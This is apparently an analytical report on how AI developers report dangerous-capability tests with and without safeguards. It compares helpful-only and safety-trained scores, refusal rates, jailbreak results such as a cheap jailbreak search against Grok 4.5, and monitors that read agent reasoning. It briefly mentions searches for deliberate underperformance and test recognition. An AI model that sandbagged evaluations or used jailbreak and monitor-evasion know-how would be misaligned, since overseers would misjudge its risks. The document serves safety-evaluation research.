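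OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, capability results in each category and its reasons for releasing a model. For models above the High threshold, it also promises information about the safeguards. It may shorten or withhold details to protect safety or intellectual property, and it does not promise separate scores with and without safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, notes that the policy contains little about the evaluations themselves, so readers have to turn to the system cards, where it finds the evaluations mixed in quality.

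The new policy also removed persuasion from the categories that OpenAI tracks, along with the tests that had compared versions of o1 on manipulation. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers.

### o3 and GPT-5 under the second framework

OpenAI's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) was the first report under the new policy. It replaced "pre-mitigation" with "helpful-only" and called the version intended for release the "launch candidate". It still reported some results for both versions. On the long questions about biological threats, the helpful-only versions of both models scored above 20% in every category, while the launch candidates refused all the operational planning steps.

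On other tests, OpenAI ran several versions and drew attention to the best one. The helpful-only o3 scored highest on a set of real software problems, at 71%. The launch candidate scored highest, at 44%, on a test of reproducing changes that OpenAI's engineers had made to the company's code. On ProtocolQA, the helpful-only o3 with web access was the one version that beat the median expert's 42%. OpenAI names the version for each of these results. For the hacking challenges, it attributes a score of 59% at the professional level to "o3" without naming the version.

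The main safeguard result came from a separate test. Outside testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological help from the models and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated the effect of a new monitor, a reasoning model that can block answers. In the simulation, the monitor caught all but four of the conversations, or 98.7%.

If the 309 conversations were a random sample, the true miss rate would probably lie between about 0.4% and 3.3%. That range understates how hard it would be to stop a real attacker, who can try another approach after being blocked. OpenAI acknowledges that its simulation did not account for such retries and relies on human monitoring to address them. Because o3 did not reach the High threshold, the framework did not require a full Safeguards Report.

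#### Helpful-only versions that scored lower

The GPT-5 report (OpenAI, 2025) contains some of OpenAI's clearest paired results. The nonprofit SecureBio tested GPT-5's main reasoning model and o3, each with and without safety training, and ran each test ten times.

| Test | GPT-5, safety-trained | GPT-5, helpful-only | o3, safety-trained | o3, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 46.0% | 40.6% | 44.8% | 40.4% |
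| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 46.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 41.1% |
| World-Class Bio | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 47.3% |

The helpful-only versions scored lower in six of the eight comparisons, by as much as 12 percentage points. Refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so they could have lowered the safety-trained models' scores only slightly. Chance variation between runs cannot explain the largest gaps. On the pathogen test, GPT-5's two scores differ by about eight times the standard error of the difference.

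The training that removes refusals may have damaged the models' skills, or the released versions may have had more training of other kinds. The two GPT-5 versions were also dated 13 days apart, so they may have differed in more than their safety training. Publishing only the helpful-only score would have understated GPT-5's knowledge of dangerous pathogens by nearly 11 points. On tests that do not provoke refusals, the higher of the two scores is the better estimate of a model's ability.

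The pattern reversed on longer tasks that looked more dangerous. The safety-trained GPT-5 refused every prompt in SecureBio's long written tests and in its agent tests, in which a model works through a task step by step. The helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on designing DNA fragments, 0.579 when the fragments also had to evade screening, and 0.15 on programming a laboratory robot, where people scored 0.22. Readers would therefore need the safety-trained version's scores for most of the knowledge tests and the helpful-only version's scores for the practical ones to know GPT-5's full ability.

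#### What the verdict leaves out

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It wanted the safeguards ready before a later update made them necessary. That is a sensible precaution, but it makes the rating harder to interpret, because "High" could mean either that a model has clearly crossed the threshold or that it has come close enough for OpenAI to prepare.

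Some of the safeguard results were relative too. OpenAI had 25 specialists with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing ask GPT-5 and o3 for help planning violent attacks, without telling them which model was which. The specialists judged GPT-5 safer 65% of the time, partly because it gave less detail. This shows that GPT-5 improved on o3, but not how much useful help it still gave.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

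By 2026, a single OpenAI report could include scores from several versions of a model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported the strongest configuration's scores on the knowledge tests. This avoids the problem seen in the GPT-5 scores, but readers cannot see how safety training affected each score.

Astra's knowledge scores came from an ordinary pre-release version and its DNA-screening score from a helpful-only one, while OpenAI corrected the ProtocolQA score for refusals. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but comparing these scores requires even more care because they may differ due to the version or the treatment of refusals as well as the skill being tested.

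OpenAI has also returned to running the same test with different safeguards, despite having called that approach flawed. It reports two exploit-writing scores for Astra, one under the standard safeguards and one under the setting for approved defenders. These scores show what each group of customers can get from the model. They don't show what a jailbreaker could get, because the lower score comes from ordinary requests.

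The earlier CyberGym experiment came closer to answering that, because OpenAI used the same jailbreak with and without blocking. Including an attack fixes much of the problem with repeating a capability test on a safeguarded model, and it keeps the shared scale that the second framework lacks.

The capability result still influences security, as the pre-mitigation score did in 2023. OpenAI introduced stricter controls for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Monitors also read the model's reasoning whenever it acts as an agent, including during training and evaluation, and can trigger a security response that interrupts risky actions. These controls guard against theft and against the company's own test versions, since a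 helpful-only agent might attempt a harmful action the released model would refuse.

### Anthropic's test versions from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6

OpenAI notes that its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when Anthropic must strengthen its protections. The companies differ more in which model versions they test.

The missing refusal rate can matter a great deal for the "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. Suppose such a version scored 40% on a test that counts refusals as wrong answers. Its true ability could be no higher than 45% if it refused 5% of the questions, but could be as high as 70% if it refused 30%.

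By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was testing at least four versions of the model for dangerous capabilities: two partly trained ones, the final model and a helpful-only model. Testing several versions helps because, as the GPT-5 results show, safety training and the training that removes refusals can each lower a score, so no single version is sure to show everything a model can do. Testing an early version can also reveal a dangerous ability while the developer still has time to respond.

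Taking the highest score from four versions of a model gives a developer a cautious basis for deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. The disadvantage is that the score is hard to interpret unless the report names the version that produced it. The highest score on one test may come from the helpful-only model and the highest on another from the final release, and comparing those two scores would not show the effect of refusals.

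Anthropic's search for sandbagging and refusals covered the same four versions. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts has about a 95% chance of including a behaviour at least once if it occurs in 0.3% of all transcripts. If Anthropic divided the sample evenly, each version would have had 250 transcripts, and a behaviour would need to occur in about 1.2% of that version's transcripts to have the same chance of appearing. The search was therefore likely to find common problems but less likely to find rare ones in a particular version.

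### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released one model as two products that differ in their safeguards, as the test conditions do. The public gets Claude Fable 5, which has the outer safeguards, and trusted partners get Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant ones.

Mythos almost certainly still has refusal training. Anthropic reported refusal rates for Mythos 5.1 that are similar to those of other recent Claude models, which would be very surprising in a model trained not to refuse.

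This evidence is strongest for openly malicious requests about coding and computer use. A model might refuse those and still answer nearly every advanced virology question from a trusted laboratory. A Mythos score could therefore be close to the helpful-only result on such questions, but far below it on a task such as designing sequences to evade DNA screening, which GPT-5.6's refusal training was enough to stop.

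A full comparison would therefore need three results for the same test:

| Version | Refusal training | Additional outer safeguards | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | No | No | 80% |
| Mythos | Yes | No | 60% |
| Fable | Yes | Yes | 5% |

In this example, refusal training accounts for 20 percentage points and the outer safeguards for another 55. Someone who treated Mythos as the model without safeguards would put its ability at 60% and underestimate what a thief could get from it after removing the refusals. The subtraction is approximate because a helpful-only version may have lost some skill in training. If the model's true ability were 90% instead of 80%, refusal training would account for 30 points.

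When Fable's safeguards flag a biology request, Opus 5 answers it. Counting those answers in Fable's score is right for measuring what a Fable customer can get. To show how well the safeguards detect dangerous requests, Anthropic would also need to report how many requests the safeguards passed to Opus 5.

### Strengths of the two designs

The companies' approaches are useful for different purposes, and the best evidence depends on whose access the reader is worried about.

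| Person seeking dangerous help | Best evidence from OpenAI | Best evidence from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who steals the weights | The higher of the helpful-only and safety-trained scores | The highest score from several versions, including a helpful-only one |
| A vetted customer | Scores under trusted access | Scores for Mythos |
| An ordinary user of the public product | Scores with all the standard safeguards on | Scores for Fable |
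| A jailbreaker | The same capability test with an attack, while the safeguards run | The same kind of test on Fable |

OpenAI's early pairs of pre- and post-mitigation scores were the easiest to understand. They showed, for example, that o3-mini would order DNA before mitigation but not after. They were also easy to misread, because the post-mitigation score came from plain requests and OpenAI did not publish both scores for every test. Its later reports contain much better evidence about monitoring and jailbreaks, but readers have to work out which version of the model produced each result and often cannot connect that result to a measure of capability.

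Anthropic's two configurations are both real products, so the Mythos and Fable results describe what customers can do. A helpful-only score describes a model that only the company and a few evaluators are meant to use. Partners with access to Mythos can also check some of Anthropic's results independently. Testing real products makes it easier to measure the outer safeguards, because Anthropic does not have to build a special version and risk changing the model's skills.

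OpenAI's design more directly measures what a thief could do with a stolen model, provided that OpenAI also reports the safety-trained score where that is higher. Testing Fable without its outer safeguards does not reproduce what a thief could do, because the thief could also retrain the model. Anthropic could fill this gap with results from its helpful-only versions, which would be most useful on the same tasks that it gives to Mythos and Fable.

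## How Google, xAI, Meta and Chinese developers report

To interpret a dangerous capability score, a reader needs to know which version of the model the developer tested, whether the report gives results both with and without safeguards, and how often the model refused. xAI's recent reports include most of this information, though it is not entirely clear which safeguards xAI removed. Google now assesses capabilities and safeguards separately. In 2025, Meta and the main Chinese developers published much less, even though several of their models were open-weight, the kind that most needs testing without safeguards.

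### Google from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 4

Bowen and colleagues found that Google tested the dangerous capabilities of Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Google said the model refused more often than its predecessors, but gave no refusal rates. This makes comparisons between models unreliable. Suppose true accuracy rises from 50% to 60% from one model to the next, while the refusal rate rises from 10% to 30%, and refusals count as wrong answers. The score falls from 45% to 42%, so the more capable model looks safer.

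A model's scores can also rise because its developer made it more willing to answer. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the 2.5 models as dramatically more helpful than the 2.0 and 1.5 models. If they also refused less, part of any rise in their scores with safeguards on would come from willingness rather than skill.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) considered this a breach of a promise Google made at the White House in July 2023 to publish safety reports for its major models. Google later published its results. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, included them in a November 2025 comparison of eight developers.

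Google's biology and chemistry tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro were mostly multiple-choice, including WMDP and a virology test. Models rarely refuse such questions, so the scores were probably close to pre-mitigation results even if the safeguards were on. Experts also asked the model open-ended and adversarial questions. A safeguarded model might have refused many of these, so the experts' judgement depends much more on whether the safeguards were on.

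Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed Google's early-warning line for help with cyberattacks but stayed below it for weapons. The cyber result shows that the model has the ability, whether or not safeguards were on during the test. But the model may have stayed below the weapons line only because it refused requests, so the test conditions matter more for interpreting that result.

By November 2025, Google was publishing a separate document on severe risks. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google concluded that the model had not reached any of the company's capability thresholds, which Google calls critical capability levels.

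Google then reused that conclusion for a smaller model. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* argues that Flash is unlikely to reach a level that Gemini 3 Pro did not, because Flash is less capable. This is reasonable evidence about capability, but not about safeguards. AISI's jailbreak tests showed that a model's general ability explains little of its resistance to attack, so a weaker model may be easier to jailbreak. Developers may be more tempted to reuse results as releases speed up. Google listed cards for four successive Flash models, from 3.5 to 3.8, between May and September 2026.

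#### Whether the safeguards were on for Gemini 4

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) separates the two kinds of test more clearly. Its sections on weapons and cyberattacks cover threat models, capability levels and outside testing. The weapons section also considers whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed. A later section deals with the safeguards, including how much dangerous use they cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks.

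This arrangement resembles OpenAI's separate assessments of capabilities and safeguards. Readers cannot tell from it whether Google removed refusals before measuring capability, because a developer can report the two tests in separate sections and still run both on the same safeguarded model.

Google's policy makes it likely, but not certain, that the company tests its models without safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the critical levels by the severe risk a model could pose "without additional mitigations". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Google among seven developers whose policies include drawing out a model's full capabilities. A score lowered by refusals would be poor evidence under such a policy. But "additional" could mean only the measures added around a finished model, which would leave refusal training in place during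 the test.

The evidence is more direct for Gemini 4 Carbon, a cyber defence model that Google announced in late October 2026 and offered only to trusted defenders. The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Google measured the model's public cyber scores without guardrails, including 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a security benchmark. An "AI-assisted" editorial staff produced the article, so it is weak evidence. Carbon may also have refused some requests during testing, as Meta's Llama 3 did when it was described as "without guardrails". Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, whose newest entry was dated November 5, listed Argon but not Carbon.

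### xAI's split between refusals and capabilities

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. By August 20, xAI had published a card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports capability tests with the safeguards removed and refusal tests with them in place, and the company's later cards keep the two kinds of test apart.

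| Test | Safeguards | Grok 4 in the API, August 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Removed | 60% | 54.5% | 67.4% |
| WMDP biology | Removed | 87% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| WMDP chemistry | Removed | 83% | 77.5% | 85.3% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Removed | 79% | 81.4% | 90.1% |
| Harmful requests answered | On | 0% | 0% | 0.93% |

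The API is the service that other companies' software uses to access the model. xAI used only the text questions in the virology test for the first two models, but included images for Grok 4.6. The set of harmful requests also changed, so the last row does not show that Grok became less safe.

The capability and refusal tests use different questions, so their results are not paired. Grok 4's refusal test contained thousands of requests, in six languages, for help with serious crimes, while the virology test contains questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Readers therefore can't work out how much of the 60% virology score an ordinary Grok user could reach. It might be nearly all, since questions about failed experiments seldom look criminal.

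The refusal results also help little in judging the risk from stolen model weights. xAI found that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when its system prompt, the instructions placed before each conversation, included a refusal policy. The system prompt is not part of the weights, so a thief could leave it out.

#### What xAI removed

xAI does not explain how it removed Grok 4's safeguards. Switching off the system prompt and the input filters would be easy, but the model also had safety training, which is in its weights. The card describes no helpful-only version and gives no refusal rate for the capability tests.

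Scores also varied by product. The version of Grok 4 on xAI's website scored 71% on the virology test, 11 points more than the API version, although xAI had removed the safeguards from both. This gap is larger than the 7-point difference between the pre- and post-mitigation scores of OpenAI's deep research on a virology test. xAI doesn't explain the gap, but the two products may have had different instructions or tools.

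xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) names the tested version as a near-final checkpoint. xAI concluded that Grok 4 Fast's dangerous capabilities approached but stayed below Grok 4's, although it scored slightly higher on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. On CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it solved 30%, compared with Grok 4's 43%. That is a difference of only about five challenges.

The Grok 4 card is clearer about a test that xAI did not run, on help with radiological or nuclear weapons. The company skipped it because it expected governments' control of information and materials to limit what a model could add. Readers can dispute that reasoning, but if xAI had left the subject out, they could not have known whether it had skipped the test or withheld the result.

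#### Grok 4.6 and the meaning of "unrestricted"

SpaceXAI, xAI's newer business name, ran the capability tests in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) without production safeguards because they would have masked the model's full ability. Unless the card states otherwise, the results come from the final released checkpoint. Outside evaluators also received an "unrestricted" configuration, and their findings supported the company's own cyber results.

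Without safeguards, Grok 4.6 scored 79.7% on CyberGym. With safeguards on, it complied with 6.9% of the risky requests in HackerBench, SpaceXAI's own hacking test, and refused none of the harmless ones. These results show that the model has considerable hacking ability and that the safeguards block most of the requests SpaceXAI wants blocked, but not what an attacker would score on CyberGym with the safeguards on, which OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

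The "final deployed checkpoint" of Grok 4.6 includes training to refuse requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm. If SpaceXAI removed only the filters and system prompts, the model could still have refused some test questions.

One biology result suggests that this may have happened. SpaceXAI ran its biology tests without production safeguards unless it stated otherwise, yet it reports that Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most severe requests in BioUseBench, an internal set of biology requests. Either the safeguards were on for this test, which SpaceXAI does not mention, or the model refused about nine in ten of these requests without them. In the second case, the model's scores on dangerous-looking tasks could greatly understate what it could do if someone stole and retrained it.

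Another internal test, Biosecurity VCT, is hard to classify as either kind of result. It combines questions the model should answer and questions it should refuse into a single accuracy score, which was 47.8% for Grok 4.6. If correct refusals count as correct answers, the score could rise because the model knows more or because it refuses better.

Scores on tests with the same name may not be comparable between developers. Grok 4.6 scored 79.6% on open-ended ProtocolQA questions, nearly twice GPT-6 Astra's 41%. Grok 4.5 had scored 87.0%. Both Grok scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 108, the number of questions in OpenAI's version, so SpaceXAI may have used the same set. Such a large gap between two frontier models probably reflects differences in marking or test set-up as well as skill. SpaceXAI does not explain why Grok 4.6 answered eight fewer questions correctly than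 Grok 4.5.

#### Jailbreak rates

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has a surprising result. With extended reasoning, the model answered 7% of the requests it should have refused. When xAI added jailbreaks to the same kind of request, the rate fell to 2%. An effective jailbreak should raise it. The added text may have alerted the model that something was wrong, so the lower rate shows that Grok 4.1 recognised these particular attacks, and little about how it would handle better ones.

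Grok 4.5 is a clearer example. SpaceXAI reported that the model complied with 0.73% of requests in a standard set of jailbreaks, but FAR.AI spent $58 on a search and found a jailbreak that worked in every field. SpaceXAI's figure is an average over attacks that mostly failed. An attacker needs only one that succeeds, so the cost of finding it is more informative than the average.

SpaceXAI reports a lower rate of 0.04% for Grok 4.6 on the standard set, but compliance on StrongREJECT rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Neither figure shows what a new search like FAR.AI's would find.

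SpaceXAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (September 2026), gives only results with safeguards. It states that the model let through 3.3% of risky requests on a newer version of HackerBench. This figure isn't directly comparable with Grok 4.6's 6.9%, because the test had changed. Grok 4.7 has a larger base model, so Grok 4.6's capability scores probably understate what it can do. SpaceXAI gives selected security partners access to the new model's attack skills, and a score for that configuration would show what those partners can do.

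### A threshold for what the model will answer

Developers usually set thresholds for what a model can do, but xAI also set one for how often its safeguarded model answers restricted queries about dangerous capabilities. Its August 2025 risk framework aimed for an answer rate below 1 in 20 on these queries, according to the news article *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*.

Such a limit is useful because anyone with the questions can check it. Grok 4.1's 7% answer rate is above 5%, but this does not establish a breach because that test covers many crimes outside the restricted categories.

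The limit is also weaker than it sounds because it applies to single attempts and does not account for repeated ones. If a model answered a random 5% of attempts, someone who tried 20 phrasings of a request would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real refusals are not random, and a model may refuse the same request every time, so the actual chance could be much lower. A developer can also meet the limit by choosing questions that its model readily refuses.

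A limit on what a model answers doesn't replace a limit on its capability. METR includes xAI among the developers with capability thresholds, but not among the seven whose policies include full elicitation. Microsoft's policy combines capability and refusal in a single scale. In the excerpts METR quotes, a model can count as low-risk for weapons because it "does not respond" to queries about attacks, so a highly capable model that refuses could receive the same rating as one without the capability.

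xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, also covers tendencies such as deception and excessive agreement with users. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 scored below this framework's thresholds for dangerous knowledge, but does not print their values beside the scores. The omission matters because the scores are high. Human experts averaged 22.1% on the virology test, about a third of Grok 4.6's 67.4%. Without the threshold values, a reader cannot tell how close the model came to them.

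xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, applies the same framework to weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. That model can work as a single agent or as several agents together, and xAI tested the single agent unless it stated otherwise. If a group of agents does better on a long task, the single agent's scores understate what customers can use.

### Meta from Llama 3.1 to Muse Spark

When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B as an open-weight model in 2024, it summarised its weapons testing in one sentence, saying it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Bowen and colleagues object that readers can't tell whether Meta tested the model with or without its refusals.

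This missing detail could change what the finding means. If the testers used a version that refused requests, the lack of uplift may show only that it refused them. The finding would be good evidence that the release was safe if the version answered everything, though readers would still need to know how many people took part, what they attempted and how large an effect the test could have detected.

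Meta gave little more information for Llama 4 in 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta mentioned expert-designed tests of whether the model could help people plan or carry out attacks, but did not disclose their methods, scope or risk classification. Meta gave somewhat more detail on cybersecurity, describing the threats it considered and how it built its challenges.

Meta's policy requires stronger evidence than these reports provide. METR's comparison lists Meta among the developers that commit to full elicitation. Meta sets its thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out particular threat scenarios, such as a small group with modest skills completing complex laboratory work. It promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. For an open-weight model, a refusal that users can train away should not count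 as mitigation.

Meta's reporting appears to have improved in 2026. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of safety documents, places Meta's Muse Spark in a newer phase of reporting, with more explicit thresholds, scorecards and outside evaluations. These make it easier to follow how a developer reached its conclusions, but reports still need to state whether the safeguards were on for each score.

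### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot

In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found no safety evaluation in the model card for DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba had published a brief test of Qwen2, which seldom complied with requests involving crime, fraud, pornography or privacy. This post-mitigation result covers ordinary misuse and does not show whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

The pattern continued through 2025. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1. In November, the institute again found no mention of dangerous capability tests for R1, and it found none for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. It noted that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had run its final safety tests on the released version of GLM-4.6, but it found no description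 of tests for weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research.

These findings cover only what the companies published, and a company may have tested its model and kept the results private or shared them with a government. The findings also predate newer models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. In December 2025, METR listed twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy. None of the four Chinese developers was among them, so readers also had no stated threshold for judging any results.

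The institute's comparison did not include Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Those models are capable enough that how Moonshot reports dangerous capabilities matters. In tests that SpaceXAI cites, Kimi K3 completed 48.1% of a set of very long software tasks, compared with 31.9% for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI left Kimi K3 out of its chart of hacking ability. For other developers' models, it used published results without safeguards where available, so Moonshot may not have published any, though SpaceXAI could have had another reason for leaving Kimi K3 out.

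### Why a safeguarded score says least about open weights

With an open-weight model, each user decides whether to keep the safeguards. The users most likely to remove the refusals are also the most interested in the dangerous answers, so a score measured with safeguards on reflects what the least dangerous users can get from the model. Such a score can hide an ability completely, as it did when the released gpt-oss scored zero on the long biological threat questions.

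A score measured with safeguards on still reflects how the model behaves when a business installs it unchanged. A developer could make the score much more informative by also publishing the refusal rate, because a rate near zero would show that refusals had hidden little of the model's capability.

Bowen and colleagues add that people can use open-weight models to develop attacks that also work on closed ones. Neither result measures this risk, because a model with little dangerous knowledge might still help an attacker find a jailbreak for a more capable closed model.

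Outside researchers can partly make up for poor reporting on open-weight models, because they can download a model, remove its refusals and test it without the developer's permission. But their results arrive after the release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights, so only the developer can test the model in time to affect the decision to release it.

### The developers compared

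Even careful comparisons of developers can miss the effect of safeguards. The Future of Life Institute recorded each company's benchmarks, human baselines and thresholds, but it mentioned helpful-only versions for Anthropic alone, although OpenAI had published helpful-only results for GPT-5. It also credited several companies with testing the version they released. Those tests match the product, but the model may have been refusing during them.

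The table below compares one recent report from each developer. Some developers have since released newer models. The entries for Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu follow the institute's November 2025 findings and cover only dangerous capabilities. "Not stated" means the developer did not publish the information, though it may still have run a test. A dash marks a point that remains unsettled.

| Developer | Report | Pre-mitigation results | Post-mitigation results | Tested version named? |
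|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | For some tests, including a helpful-only score for evading DNA screening | Exploit-writing score under standard safeguards; refusal and jailbreak tests | Yes, for several results |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Helpful-only version used for the test of influence campaigns | Refusal rates for malicious coding and computer use | Yes, for the influence test |
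| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Capability assessments; whether refusals were removed is unsettled | Safeguard coverage and jailbreak tests | — |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Scores without production safeguards; refusal training may have remained | Refusal and jailbreak rates, on different questions | Yes, the final released checkpoint |
| Meta | Llama 4, 2025 | Tests mentioned; whether safeguards were on not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
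| DeepSeek | R1, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-4.6, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, the released version |
| Moonshot | — | — | — | — |

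## What a report should state and who should see it

A developer could close many of the gaps in its model report with a few sentences naming the version it tested and the safeguards it left on. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, covers what those sentences should contain for chemical and biological benchmarks, but it does not require developers to test both with and without safeguards. Some test details are too sensitive to publish, so developers may show them only to a government or an outside evaluator.

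### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

STREAM has 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues revised after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and, in most cases, a further one for full credit. A developer gets one point for meeting both and half a point for meeting only the minimum. The information has to appear in the model report itself, so a human comparison score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper gets no credit.

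Four criteria matter most for telling pre-mitigation results from post-mitigation ones:

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name the versions tested, and state whether any is identical to the released model and whether its safeguards were complete or reduced | If the developer tested only other versions, estimate how their capability differs from the released model's |
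| Safeguards | Name the safeguards active in each evaluation, and state whether testers tried to get past them or used a version with fewer safeguards | Describe how rigorous those attempts were, or explain why there were none; where relevant, disclose how far refusals affected the test |
| Uncertainty | Give a confidence interval or similar measure | Also give the number of test runs |
| Other test conditions | Give results under major changes, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that there were no such tests | Give the figures in a readable form, or explain why there were no such tests |

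McCaslin and colleagues give sample wording for the safeguards criterion, using an invented model with refusal training, a keyword filter and unlearning (further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge). Its testers used 47 jailbreak techniques, 39 ways around the filter and 3 ways to recover the unlearned knowledge. A team took 240 hours to develop these methods, and they spent another 12 hours on one benchmark with many refusals. Figures like these help a reader distinguish a serious attack from a few plain requests.

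STREAM requires developers to disclose the test conditions but not to report results both with and without safeguards, although McCaslin and colleagues consider testing both ways ideal. A developer could earn full credit on all four criteria after testing only the protected product. It would have to name the safeguards and explain why nobody tried to get past them and why it ran no tests under other conditions. In the sample table of alternative conditions, only the software tools, length limits and number of attempts change, while the model is the same "final model" throughout.

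Readers of such a report would know that refusals might have lowered the score, but not what the model could do for someone who stole it. McCaslin and colleagues didn't ask for more because they wanted safety teams to be able to meet the standard by describing work they already do, often in a few sentences. That is a reasonable compromise for a model far below any capability threshold, but a report on an open-weight model or a model near a threshold should include the pre-mitigation result.

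STREAM grades only the quality of reporting, so a developer can get full marks for a clear account of a poor test. The first version also leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to other dangers, such as cyberattacks.

### How three reports from 2025 compared with the standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. For most benchmarks, two analysts graded the reporting independently, then settled disagreements with a third. The companies' safety teams could object before the grades became final.

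OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for its long questions about biological threats. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google at most 5 of 19. In the overall comparison, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, and the other seven were not met by any.

The researchers published their grades for each criterion, including the one on safeguards, in a spreadsheet. Their discussion focuses on other omissions. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the evidence that would have changed its conclusions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives some information about safeguards, listing tests of helpful-only versions for Anthropic and OpenAI but none for Google. Readers of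 Google's report therefore had the least evidence about whether refusals had affected its scores.

Other missing details can distort a comparison as much as the safeguards do. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, which designed the test, required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format probably hid the improvement. A developer that compares results with and without safeguards needs to use the same question format for both.

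Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When researchers added published human scores, they found that the model outscored experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison is rough because some of the human scores came from a harder format, but readers can still learn more about the danger from it than from a comparison with Google's previous model.

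### A model entry with both results

The following entry shows how a developer could report one benchmark. The model, Larch 3, and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Skill tested | Finding the mistake in a failed virology experiment, a likely obstacle for a novice |
| Questions | 200 questions with written answers, one attempt each |
| Marking | Two virologists marked each answer without knowing which version wrote it |
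| Versions | Larch 3-R, the released checkpoint; Larch 3-H, the same checkpoint after training to remove refusals |
| Attempts to get past the safeguards | Four testers spent 80 hours in total; the results include their best jailbreak |
| Threshold, set before testing | A helpful-only score below 50% would be evidence that the model lacks this skill |
| Human comparison | 15 virologists averaged 44% on the same questions |

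| Condition | Safeguards on | Refused | Correct, counting refusals as wrong (95% confidence interval) | Correct among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch 3-H | None | 2 (1%) | 124, or 62% (55–69%) | 63% |
| Larch 3-R, plain requests | Refusal training and classifiers | 90 (45%) | 60, or 30% (24–36%) | 55% |
| Larch 3-R, jailbroken | Refusal training and classifiers | 40 (20%) | 92, or 46% (39–53%) | 58% |

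The developer adds one more figure: Larch 3-H correctly answered 64 of the 90 questions that Larch 3-R refused when asked plainly.

A reader who saw only the 30% score might think the model was well below the 50% threshold. The helpful-only version scored 62%, above both the threshold and the human average. Correcting the 30% for refusals gives about 55%, which is still too low because the helpful-only version did better on the refused questions (71%) than on the rest.

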